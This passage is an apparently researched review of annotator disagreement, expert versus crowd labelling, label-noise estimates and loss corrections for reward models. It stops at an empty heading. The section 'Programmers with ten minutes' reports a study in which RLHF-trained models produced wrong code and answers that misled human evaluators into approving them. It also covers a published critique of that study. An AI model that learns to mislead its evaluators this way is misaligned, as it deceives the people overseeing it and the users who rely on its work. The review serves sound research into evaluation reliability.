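If annotators disagree because they weigh several qualities differently, asking about one quality at a time should raise agreement. It did when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators may still disagree about a single quality if it is hard to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on three qualities, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Weighted kappa was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. The 95% confidence interval for Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so agreement could have been anywhere from negligible to fairly good.

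Code provides a cleaner test, because researchers can compare two programs that both work. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair were meant to differ in one quality: the amount of commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate functions), computational complexity or readability.

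The 73 annotators had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To qualify, they had to correctly identify how the two programs differed in all eight practice pairs. In the main task, the researchers told them the difference and asked which program they would prefer in their own work. Three annotators rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strong preference for the first program) to 5 (strong preference for the second), with no midpoint.

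Mokhova and colleagues report the average distance between two people's ratings of the same pair rather than an agreement coefficient, because they don't think there is a correct answer to agree on.

| Quality | Average distance between two ratings |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who chose at random among the six ratings, with equal probability, would differ by 1.94 points on average. The annotators' ratings for commenting differed by about that much, even though they knew exactly what they were comparing. Ignorance or carelessness is unlikely to explain this. For a short program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one annotator strongly preferred the version with a comment on nearly every step, while the other two preferred the version with fewer comments.

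The ranking of the four qualities is less certain. If annotators avoided the ends of the scale when judging readability, their ratings would be closer together even if they didn't agree more. Random ratings between 1 and 4, for example, would be only 1.25 points apart on average. The distances also don't show how often two people picked the same program. Ratings of 2 and 3 favour different programs, yet they are closer together than ratings of 3 and 5, which favour the same one.

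Annotators also considered qualities they weren't supposed to judge. In one pair compared on complexity, an annotator slightly preferred the slower program because its comments were more precise. Complexity is less a matter of taste than commenting, but two annotators could still both be right if they had different input sizes in mind. A program whose running time grows exponentially with its input may be fine for ten items and useless for a thousand. Mokhova and colleagues found that some experts did make assumptions that weren't in the task.

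A developer could state those assumptions before asking for a preference. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose choosing a context first and then judging the outputs within it. They divide a reward model's error into choosing the wrong context and judging wrongly once the context is fixed. For code, the context might be a shared library that must handle large files. If annotators disagreed before reading the context and agreed afterwards, the original task was ambiguous. Any remaining disagreement could come from taste or mistakes, and the developer would need another method to tell which.

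### What reward models learn from disputed pairs

Standard reward models don't distinguish disputed pairs from clear ones. *Diverging Preferences* trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models on each dataset's combined labels, then measured the average win probability that a model gave to whichever reply it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.751 |
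| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.722 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 |

On MultiPref, the model was slightly more confident about disputed pairs than about clear ones. Training on every individual label lowered its confidence but hardly helped it distinguish the two groups, with average confidence of 0.669 for clear pairs and 0.663 for disputed ones. A language model acting as a judge also treated the groups alike, picking a winner on about 73% of clear pairs and 74% of disputed ones.

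The models hadn't learned from the text of the replies to score two replies equally when annotators were evenly split between them. Even if they had, equal scores wouldn't show whether the annotators strongly disagreed or saw no difference.

To separate those cases, the researchers trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. One version predicts the average and variance of a normal distribution from which the score is drawn. If two draws differ by less than 0.5 points, the model predicts a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

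Suppose both replies have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will strongly prefer one reply and another 23% will strongly prefer the other. Training brings these predicted shares closer to the annotators' answers.

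The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models identified disputed pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on combined labels scored 0.458 and the new model scored 0.615, while accuracy at predicting annotators' choices stayed at about 66%. On HelpSteer2, the new model scored 0.582. Another version, which predicts how many people will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648, but its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 68.3% for the standard model.

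These are improvements of up to 0.16, but more than a third of the time the better models still rank a clear pair as more divisive than a disputed one. Using them to remove disputed pairs would also remove many clear ones. High predicted variance can come from conflicting tastes or from an error that only some annotators noticed, so these models are more useful for choosing which pairs to review than for deciding which labels are wrong.

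## How much does domain expertise change the labels?

If annotators disagree because some of them miss an error, hiring people who know the subject should help. A textile expert would not choose a reply that recommends a hot wash for a wool jumper. But the expert might also care less about a friendly tone, and two textile experts might still prefer different replies. Expertise could make annotators more accurate, change which qualities they value, or make them agree more often.

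Researchers can test annotators' accuracy by planting errors in good answers or by using programs whose test results they already know. To find out whether experts value different things, they need experts and non-experts to judge the same material. NVIDIA recruited only specialists for the STEM part of HelpSteer3, so that data can't show what the specialists add. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy or differences in values, but it is a poor guide to skill. OpenAI's unscreened contractors, for example, agreed with each other more often than its screened ones did.

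### Experts and laypeople judging the same replies

MultiPref seems well suited to comparing expert and crowdworker labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field labelled each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. If the degree made no difference, an expert and a crowdworker would agree about as often as two crowdworkers do.

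*Whose Gold?* finds that experts and crowdworkers often disagree on individual pairs, but both groups' labels rank the six models in the same order. Only 27.6% of pairs had agreement both between the two experts and between the two crowdworkers. If pairs that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other, at least one group agreed internally on no more than 53% of pairs, so MultiPref can't be a case of two groups that are each consistent but have different preferences. The 53% figure counts ties as a separate answer, so it isn't comparable with the 72.6% from InstructGPT.

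Reward models trained on MultiPref may miss the pairs on which experts and crowdworkers disagree most clearly. The dataset's official labels combine the annotations by majority vote, and *ResponseRank* leaves tied pairs out of both training and testing. When both experts oppose both crowdworkers, the vote is tied two to two, so the pair is presumably left out.

The gap between experts and laypeople is easier to see in emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* compares the experts' ratings with those of laypeople:

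| Quality | Two laypeople | Two experts | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The first column is an intraclass correlation and the others are weighted kappas, but the two statistics usually give similar values. On all three qualities, experts agreed with each other far more than laypeople did.

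Laypeople could disagree with experts because they look for different qualities or because they judge the same qualities unreliably. If two laypeople rated each reply, random noise in both groups' ratings would limit the match between the lay and expert averages to about 0.61 for Soothe and 0.58 for Reframe. The observed values are close to those limits, which suggests that the laypeople mostly responded to the same qualities as the experts, but with much more noise. If so, averaging more lay ratings would remove much of the gap. These estimates are imprecise because only 60 replies had expert ratings, and the observed value for Endorse is even above its calculated limit.

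*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers' ratings were consistently biased as well as noisy. Their agreement with experts had a median weighted kappa of only 0.33, and they gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 aspects of empathy. The paper suggests that they gave speakers credit for good intentions. This generosity distorts preference labels less than scores, because an extra point for both replies doesn't change the winner. It flips a label only when one reply benefits more, for example because it sounds kind but gives bad advice.

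The person who wrote the prompt is an expert in a narrower sense. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, but that nobody checks whether they choose carefully. To check this, they propose showing users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If the stronger model's reply is better 70% of the time, a fully attentive user should choose it 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random should choose it 50% of the time.

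The method would probably misjudge some real experts. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that the stronger model gives the better reply equally often for every user. But a specialist may ask questions that neither model can answer well, see little difference between the replies and choose the stronger model barely half the time. The filter would then discard the specialist's labels as careless.

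### Confident mistakes

Annotators need expertise most when a reply is wrong but sounds right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one model began its cautious reply by saying that it didn't know much about the subject. Its authoritative reply began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

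One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the replies and another rated overall quality. The study's three researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was wider for assertive replies and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims, whereas the crowdworkers thought the cautious replies contained more.

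An assertive tone can flip a label. Suppose a cautious reply is correct and an assertive one gets a date wrong. An annotator who doesn't check the date may mark the cautious reply as the one with the error, and several such annotators could agree. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality ratings (0.68), although that may be partly because better answers sound more confident.

Hosking and colleagues mixed in replies to the wrong prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower over 97% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the result. But the crowdworkers also marked these replies as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a reply false. Disliking a reply seems to have led them to find more faults in it.

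The researchers had no special knowledge of the many subjects in the replies, and they knew what they were testing. They did take more care, so the experiment shows the effect of more careful checking rather than of subject expertise. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and their factual errors may have been easier to find than those of current models.

### Summaries before and after experts confer

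In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowdworkers and three experts rate summaries that 16 models had produced from 100 news articles. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Both groups used the same instructions and scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

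Experts agreed with each other slightly less than crowdworkers did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49). In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked those that differed by more than two points. Their alpha rose to 0.71.

Only the experts had a second round, so the gap between their 0.71 and the crowdworkers' 0.49 can't be attributed to expertise alone. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing other scores could pull experts towards the average, and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical. It is unclear how much of the rise in the experts' agreement came from correcting careless mistakes, and the same is true of the 95% that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion.

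*One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used a stricter version of this procedure. Its three raters discussed any scores two or more points apart until all three were within one point, which guaranteed high agreement whatever they thought of the summaries. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that SummEval's experts ranked systems for relevance more consistently than its crowdworkers did, but even that comparison may have used the revised scores.

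The average crowd and expert scores for each summary had a correlation close to zero, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Noise can't explain this result, although it could explain the one for emotional support. If both groups were measuring the same thing, the correlation should have been about 0.75, given how consistent each group was before the experts conferred.

The published examples suggest that crowdworkers went wrong by forming one general impression of each summary and using it for all four questions. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5 for consistency, because the facts were right. Crowdworkers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. Another summary got full marks from the experts on every question but between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowdworkers.

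SummEval has no answer key for either group's scores, so it can't show that the experts were right about coherence or relevance. *LongEval* (2023) created an answer key by planting errors in summaries of long stories, then asked people whether each summary contained an error. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all with the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rate above 90%, were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Fleiss' kappa was 0.15 for the workers and 0.71 for the freelancers.

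If the crowdworkers made independent errors, a majority vote of three would be right 68% of the time, and it would take about 27 of them to match one freelancer. The number needed is probably higher, because the crowdworkers seem to have shared some of their mistakes. If half the summaries contained errors, independent mistakes at this rate would give a kappa of about 0.06, but the observed kappa was 0.15.

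The comparison comes from a qualification test in the project's early stages, and I wouldn't read the whole 28 points as knowledge — 

the two groups probably differed in pay and patience as well. Finding a planted error in a story summary takes careful reading more than specialist training.

### Programmers with ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people with relevant skills approve wrong answers, using tasks where the correct answer was known. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In a second task, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, while able to read the passage.

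Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
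| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the first reading task, people did worse than chance after the model was trained. The programmers worked at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test.

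The effect on preference labels depends on how often people also reject correct programs. Suppose they reject a hypothetical 20% of them and prefer whichever program they approve. When one program in a pair is correct and the other is incorrect, and people approve only one, the share of labels favouring the incorrect program would rise from about 10% to 19% after RLHF.

The programmers also made many of the same mistakes. Their judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the test results. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two programmers would have been about 0.24. A majority vote would therefore have helped much less than usual.

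In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about RLHF. In their longer write-up, they report that the training code cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to 482. The model therefore usually couldn't have known the right answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose with the reward during training. Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check it.

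The criticism is convincing for the reading task, so the increases in the table are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. It is less convincing for programming, where the code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. The critics didn't repeat the experiment with people. Even before the model had RLHF, experienced Python programmers approved 30% of the wrong programs they saw.

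Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with different skill levels, so their results can't show how much a better programmer would have helped. More time might have helped just as much.

### Lending annotators a critic

A developer can give annotators a model that points out possible errors instead of hiring better experts. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then checked whether other contractors and CriticGPT could find them.

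CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular Python library works.

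One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the drawback of using CriticGPT. A function is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it checks only that the path starts with that text, so a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT spotted this. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which is not really a fault because the function wasn't asked to write to them.

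False alarms were common in CriticGPT's reviews, which contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' own. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it. Other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second annotator who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second annotators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" labels that were wrong. Some annotators may also have accepted critiques that described problems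 that weren't there.

A better review doesn't necessarily produce a better preference label. In the one experiment that measured labels directly, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests, without running either. Comments from an early GPT-4-sized critic model made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were difficult for people, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in them either. They expected more capable critics to do better, so the result shouldn't count against newer models.

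McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic may introduce its own consistent biases, which could raise both annotators' agreement and the flip rate.

### When experts disagree

Expert disagreement is a good reason not to treat any one expert's label as the truth. SummEval's experts had an alpha of only 0.41 when they worked alone. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts, not just remove it from the data.

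But the objection is strongest where there is no error to find. LongEval's freelancers were both more accurate and more consistent than the crowdworkers, because each summary either contained a planted error or didn't. On a matter of taste, replacing crowdworkers with experts replaces one set of tastes with another, and the developer still has to decide whose taste the reward model should learn. Someone who has just lost a job may want a comforting reply that a therapist would mark down, and the therapist's label isn't obviously the correct one for an assistant that talks to the public.

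The evidence that missing knowledge limits label quality is strongest for code. Programmers misjudged outputs with known answers even when they could run them, and in CodePrefBench they saw no difference between the safe and unsafe program in most pairs. No study has had novices and specialists judge the same programs with the same amount of time. LongEval has a matched comparison for summaries, but the gap between its two groups could come from differences in care as much as in knowledge. Knowledge probably matters less for programs that anyone can try out, such as games and web pages. In BigCodeArena, experts agreed with visitors about as often as with each other.

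## How are noise rates estimated, and what does noise do to training?

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset range from about 5% to 39%. The range is wide because some researchers compared the labels with other people's choices, some with the scores of other reward models, and some with a classifier's predictions. A developer correcting for noise has to decide which estimate to use, and a wrong choice can make training worse.

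### Estimates for one dataset

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's annotators and researchers corresponds to a flip rate of 24.5% if both groups choose the less popular answer at the same rate on every pair. With sampling error alone, the flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. The assumption that both groups are equally reliable affects the estimate at least as much. If the researchers had always been right, the annotators would have been wrong on 37% of the pairs.

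*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels with a committee of eight reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each model scored both replies in every pair, and the researchers counted how many preferred the reply the annotator had chosen.

| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
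|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the reward models in the committee therefore disagreed with 25.8% of the labels. The similarity to 24.5% is probably a coincidence, because a committee can disagree with a label for reasons other than an annotator's mistake. Reward models are often trained on the same datasets, such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so they can share a bias. They also have to score one reply higher even when both are bad.

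Three annotators relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, to find out what explained the votes. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In one pair that the whole committee rejected, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator had preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

Among the labels that the whole committee and most of the new annotators reversed, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to clear mistakes. The committee unanimously opposed 7.1% of labels, so mistakes of this kind make up at most about 5% of the dataset, if the small sample is representative. The labels that only part of the committee opposed surely include more mistakes. Elsewhere they present the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, but their figures don't show that.

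The researchers traced 94% of the disagreement among the new annotators to subjective requests, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% to mislabelling. Many harmlessness pairs contained two bad replies, such as two sets of tips for cheating in an exam. The original annotators had no way to reject both, so the researchers recommend adding that option.

Noise is also unevenly spread. Lin, Lu and colleagues (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, 2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and sorted 512 of the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses. GPT-4 then judged each pair 12 times. Its judgements matched fewer than half of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% in the fifth with the largest. Its repeated judgements were also less consistent on the close pairs. Each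 fifth has only about 100 pairs, and GPT-4 is no more neutral a standard than the committee, but a difference this large makes a single flip rate a poor description of the dataset.

Measuring directly how annotators split on every pair would cost too much. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the split on an evenly divided pair to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 97 labels.

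### What flagging software measures

The highest estimate, 38.97%, comes from Pan and colleagues. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags suspect labels, and divided the number of flags by the number of samples. Their method for training reward models, which uses optimal transport (a way of matching two distributions with the least total movement), then ignores that share of the data.

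Cleanlab uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag labels that may be wrong. Roughly, it flags an item if the classifier gives a different label a probability at least as high as that label's average among items that carry it. If the classifier can't tell two labels apart and gives everything a probability close to 50%, those averages are also about 50%. Small random differences would then lead Cleanlab to flag about half of the labels, even if all of them were right.

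The estimate for Anthropic's data probably has this problem. It covers 321,600 samples, twice the number of pairs, so each sample seems to be a single reply labelled "chosen" or "rejected". A reply that lists potatoes and rice as side dishes for chicken could win against an evasive answer and lose against one that adds recipes. Both labels would be right, but a classifier that sees only one reply at a time couldn't predict both.

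A reward model's test score is also evidence against the 38.97% estimate. If annotators had reversed that share of labels at random, no model could match more than 61% of them, but a model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original labels matched 72%. The true rate could still be 39%, measured against some outside standard, if annotators shared a bias that the model learned.

The table shows the estimated noise rate for each of the five datasets and the expected agreement between two annotators if they made independent errors at that rate.

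| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples flagged | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% | 97% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% | 89% |
| Anthropic's dataset | People | 38.97% | 52% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% | 50% |

The first three datasets contain scores for individual replies, so a classifier can learn from one reply at a time. The low figures may be due more to this format than to careful annotation.

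For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used the severity of harm in each reply. The nearest human figure comes from *BeaverTails*, where crowdworkers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a single reply was safe. That implies a flip rate of about 10%, seven times the share Cleanlab flagged. The datasets differ, and help from a language model may have made the PKU-SafeRLHF labels more consistent. But a classifier can learn a language model's habits, including its mistakes, and Cleanlab would then not flag them.

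HelpSteer's noise estimate of 3.58% is more accurate than it looks. The published error figures imply that only about one reply in ten counted as helpful after the researchers divided the scores into two classes. With classes this unbalanced, 93% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.62. Annotators for the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, reached a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness in its initial collection. The two kappas use different scales, so the comparison suggests only that 3.58% is somewhat low.

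SHP infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments, so it has no agreement rate between annotators to check the 47.77% figure against. Taken literally, that figure would mean that no model could match more than 52% of the labels.

The share of labels that a classifier flags as errors measures how often the labels differ from that classifier's predictions. Labelling errors raise the share, but so does a classifier that lacks the information to predict correct labels. If the classifier has learned some of the errors, it does not flag them, which lowers the share.

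### What random flips do to a reward model

Random flips pull every win probability towards 50%. If 90% of people prefer a reply and a software fault then reverses a random 24.5% of all labels, only about 70% of the recorded labels favour the reply. The score lead that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.9, but the reply still scores higher. With unlimited data, random flips at any rate below 50% would leave the reward model's choices unchanged.

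With limited data, label noise has the same effect as shrinking the dataset. For two replies of similar quality, a label with flip rate ε carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one. At a flip rate of 20%, this is 0.36, so a developer would need nearly three times as many pairs to learn equally well. The multiple rises to nearly four at 24.5% and to 25 at 40%. The increase is larger for pairs with an obvious winner, where a clean label leaves little doubt.

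To test the effect of label noise, Pan and colleagues turned the scores in three datasets into two classes, then reversed a chosen share of the training labels and left the test labels alone. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the model's predictions explain.

| Training labels reversed | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, their method | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.791 |
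| 10%, their method | 0.341 | 0.470 | 0.783 |
| 15%, their method | 0.321 | 0.464 | 0.779 |
| 20%, their method | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| 20%, ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |

Their method's R² fell only slightly as the flip rate rose, except on HelpSteer. Ordinary training did much worse at a 20% flip rate, but the difference in R² overstates the effect on choosing between replies. A model trained on labels with 20% flips learns to predict 20% and 80% where the truth is 0% and 100%, which lowers R² even if the model ranks every reply correctly.

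On PKU-SafeRLHF, this hedging could account for much of the gap. A model that hedged this way and put 93% of replies in the right class would have a mean squared error of 0.082, close to the ordinary model's 0.089. A fully confident model that was right about 94% of the time would score close to the new method's 0.057. The two models may therefore have differed more in confidence than in accuracy. The reported results don't show how often either model would pick the better reply in a pair.

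The benefits after reinforcement learning were modest. In tests with 2,000 attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, using the new method with reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF raised the share of safe replies from 72.7% to 74.5% for one language model and from 95.3% to 96.5% for another. The first gain could be due to chance. A third language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the replies were safe, and it can make mistakes.

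### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, a change to the loss can cancel the average effect of the flips. Let L(w, l) be the usual loss when the recorded winner w beats the recorded loser l, and L(l, w) the loss for the reverse. The corrected loss is:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the true winner. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the formula gives (1 − ε)·L(A, B) − ε·L(B, A), divided by 1 − 2ε. With probability ε the label is reversed, and A and B swap places in the formula. The L(B, A) terms cancel in the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. The L(A, B) terms add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(A, B), the loss on a clean label.

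The average is right, but individual pairs become more erratic as ε approaches 0.5:

| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the reversed label | Variance from flips, compared with the usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 24.5% | 1.48 | −0.48 | 3.8 times |
| 40% | 3.0 | −2.0 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

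The formula divides by zero at a 50% noise rate, as it should, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the winner.

The correction can fail well before that point. With Bradley–Terry scores, it simplifies to:

corrected loss = L(w, l) − (ε / (1 − 2ε))·(r_w − r_l)

The second term lowers the loss without limit as the model widens the lead of the recorded winner. At a flip rate of 24.5%, a lead of one point gives a loss of about −0.17, and a lead of ten points gives −4.8. A large model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore push the scores apart on all of them, including those with reversed labels. The correction needs enough data, or a sufficiently constrained model, for right and wrong labels on similar pairs to offset each other.

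The loss also needs a good estimate of the noise rate, ε. Suppose the true rate in Anthropic's data is 24.5%, but a developer uses Cleanlab's 38.97%. The loss would then contain a reward of about 0.66 for every extra point of lead, even when averaged over right and wrong labels. Underestimating the rate is safer because it only makes the model too cautious.

The correction also treats minority tastes as errors. If 70% of people prefer a reply and the developer assumes that 24.5% of labels are flips, the corrected loss raises the predicted share to 89%. That figure is right if most of the minority clicked the wrong button, but too high if they preferred the other reply.

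A gentler correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. If the flip rate is ε, the model's win probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) before the developer compares it with the label. The loss on a single label then can't exceed −log ε, or 1.41 at a flip rate of 24.5%, however low a probability the model gives that label. In the experiment with 20% flips, a correction of this type raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF only from 0.642 to 0.668.

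Soft labels have the opposite effect on the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method that assigns a target probability to each grade of preference, for example 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for the weakest. The loss is then lowest when the preferred reply scores 2.9 points higher in the first case and 0.6 points higher in the second, so the model learns to give similar scores to replies that annotators rated as close. Soft labels suit genuine differences of taste better than the corrected loss does. But developers choose the percentages by hand, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that the method doesn't explain how people choose between grades. Their own method learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

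### Dropping doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the least reliable labels did not help when they trained a reward model for summaries. For each annotator, they identified a confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but including them still gave a better reward model than leaving them out. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

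One would expect this if the errors were mostly random. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, a label that is right 65% of the time carries a quarter as much information as one that is right 80% of the time, so discarding the weaker labels loses information. The team did use its confidence levels to filter the validation data for choosing between reward models, where noise makes the models harder to tell apart.

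*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the same summary comparisons to study which pairs a model learns most from. It built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement between annotators, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one random sample. In one low-agreement pair, two summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each, while in one high-agreement pair all 22 votes went to the same summary.

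The reward model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 random test pairs, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Stiennon and colleagues added weak labels to a large number of better ones, whereas a dataset of only evenly split pairs has hardly any signal.

The more surprising result is that the highest agreement didn't produce the best model. Gooding and Mansoor think that unanimous pairs mostly teach a model to spot obvious flaws. They compared each model's scores with the expert ratings in SummEval:

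| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The figures are rank correlations. Training on the examples with the highest agreement worked best for factual consistency, and training on a spread of agreement levels worked best for coherence and relevance, which people find harder to judge. The random sample did nearly as well or better on all four qualities, so a developer would lose little by sampling at random. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample and the spread had similar mixes of agreement levels, so the difference between those two sets could be chance.

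Lin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for Anthropic's data and recommend removing pairs with a small gap between the two scores. They compare the loss on a single label with the average loss over everyone's labels. If a share p of people prefer the chosen reply and the model gives it a lead of d, the two losses differ by (1 − p)·d. They infer that a model trains best on pairs where nearly everyone prefers the chosen reply.

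But p and d rise together. If the scores match people's preferences, the difference is zero for an evenly split pair, largest when people split about 78–22, and close to zero for a nearly unanimous pair. So the argument doesn't show that close pairs in particular are harmful.

They report that filtering raised the reward model's "calibrated accuracy" and that GPT-4 rated the chat models trained with that reward model more highly. Calibrated accuracy depends on how far apart the scores are, so training on pairs with wide gaps could raise it without improving the model's choices. The filter also ignores the direction of the gap, so it keeps labels that the reward model strongly contradicts, which are the most likely to be mistakes.

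### Reversing and rechecking labels

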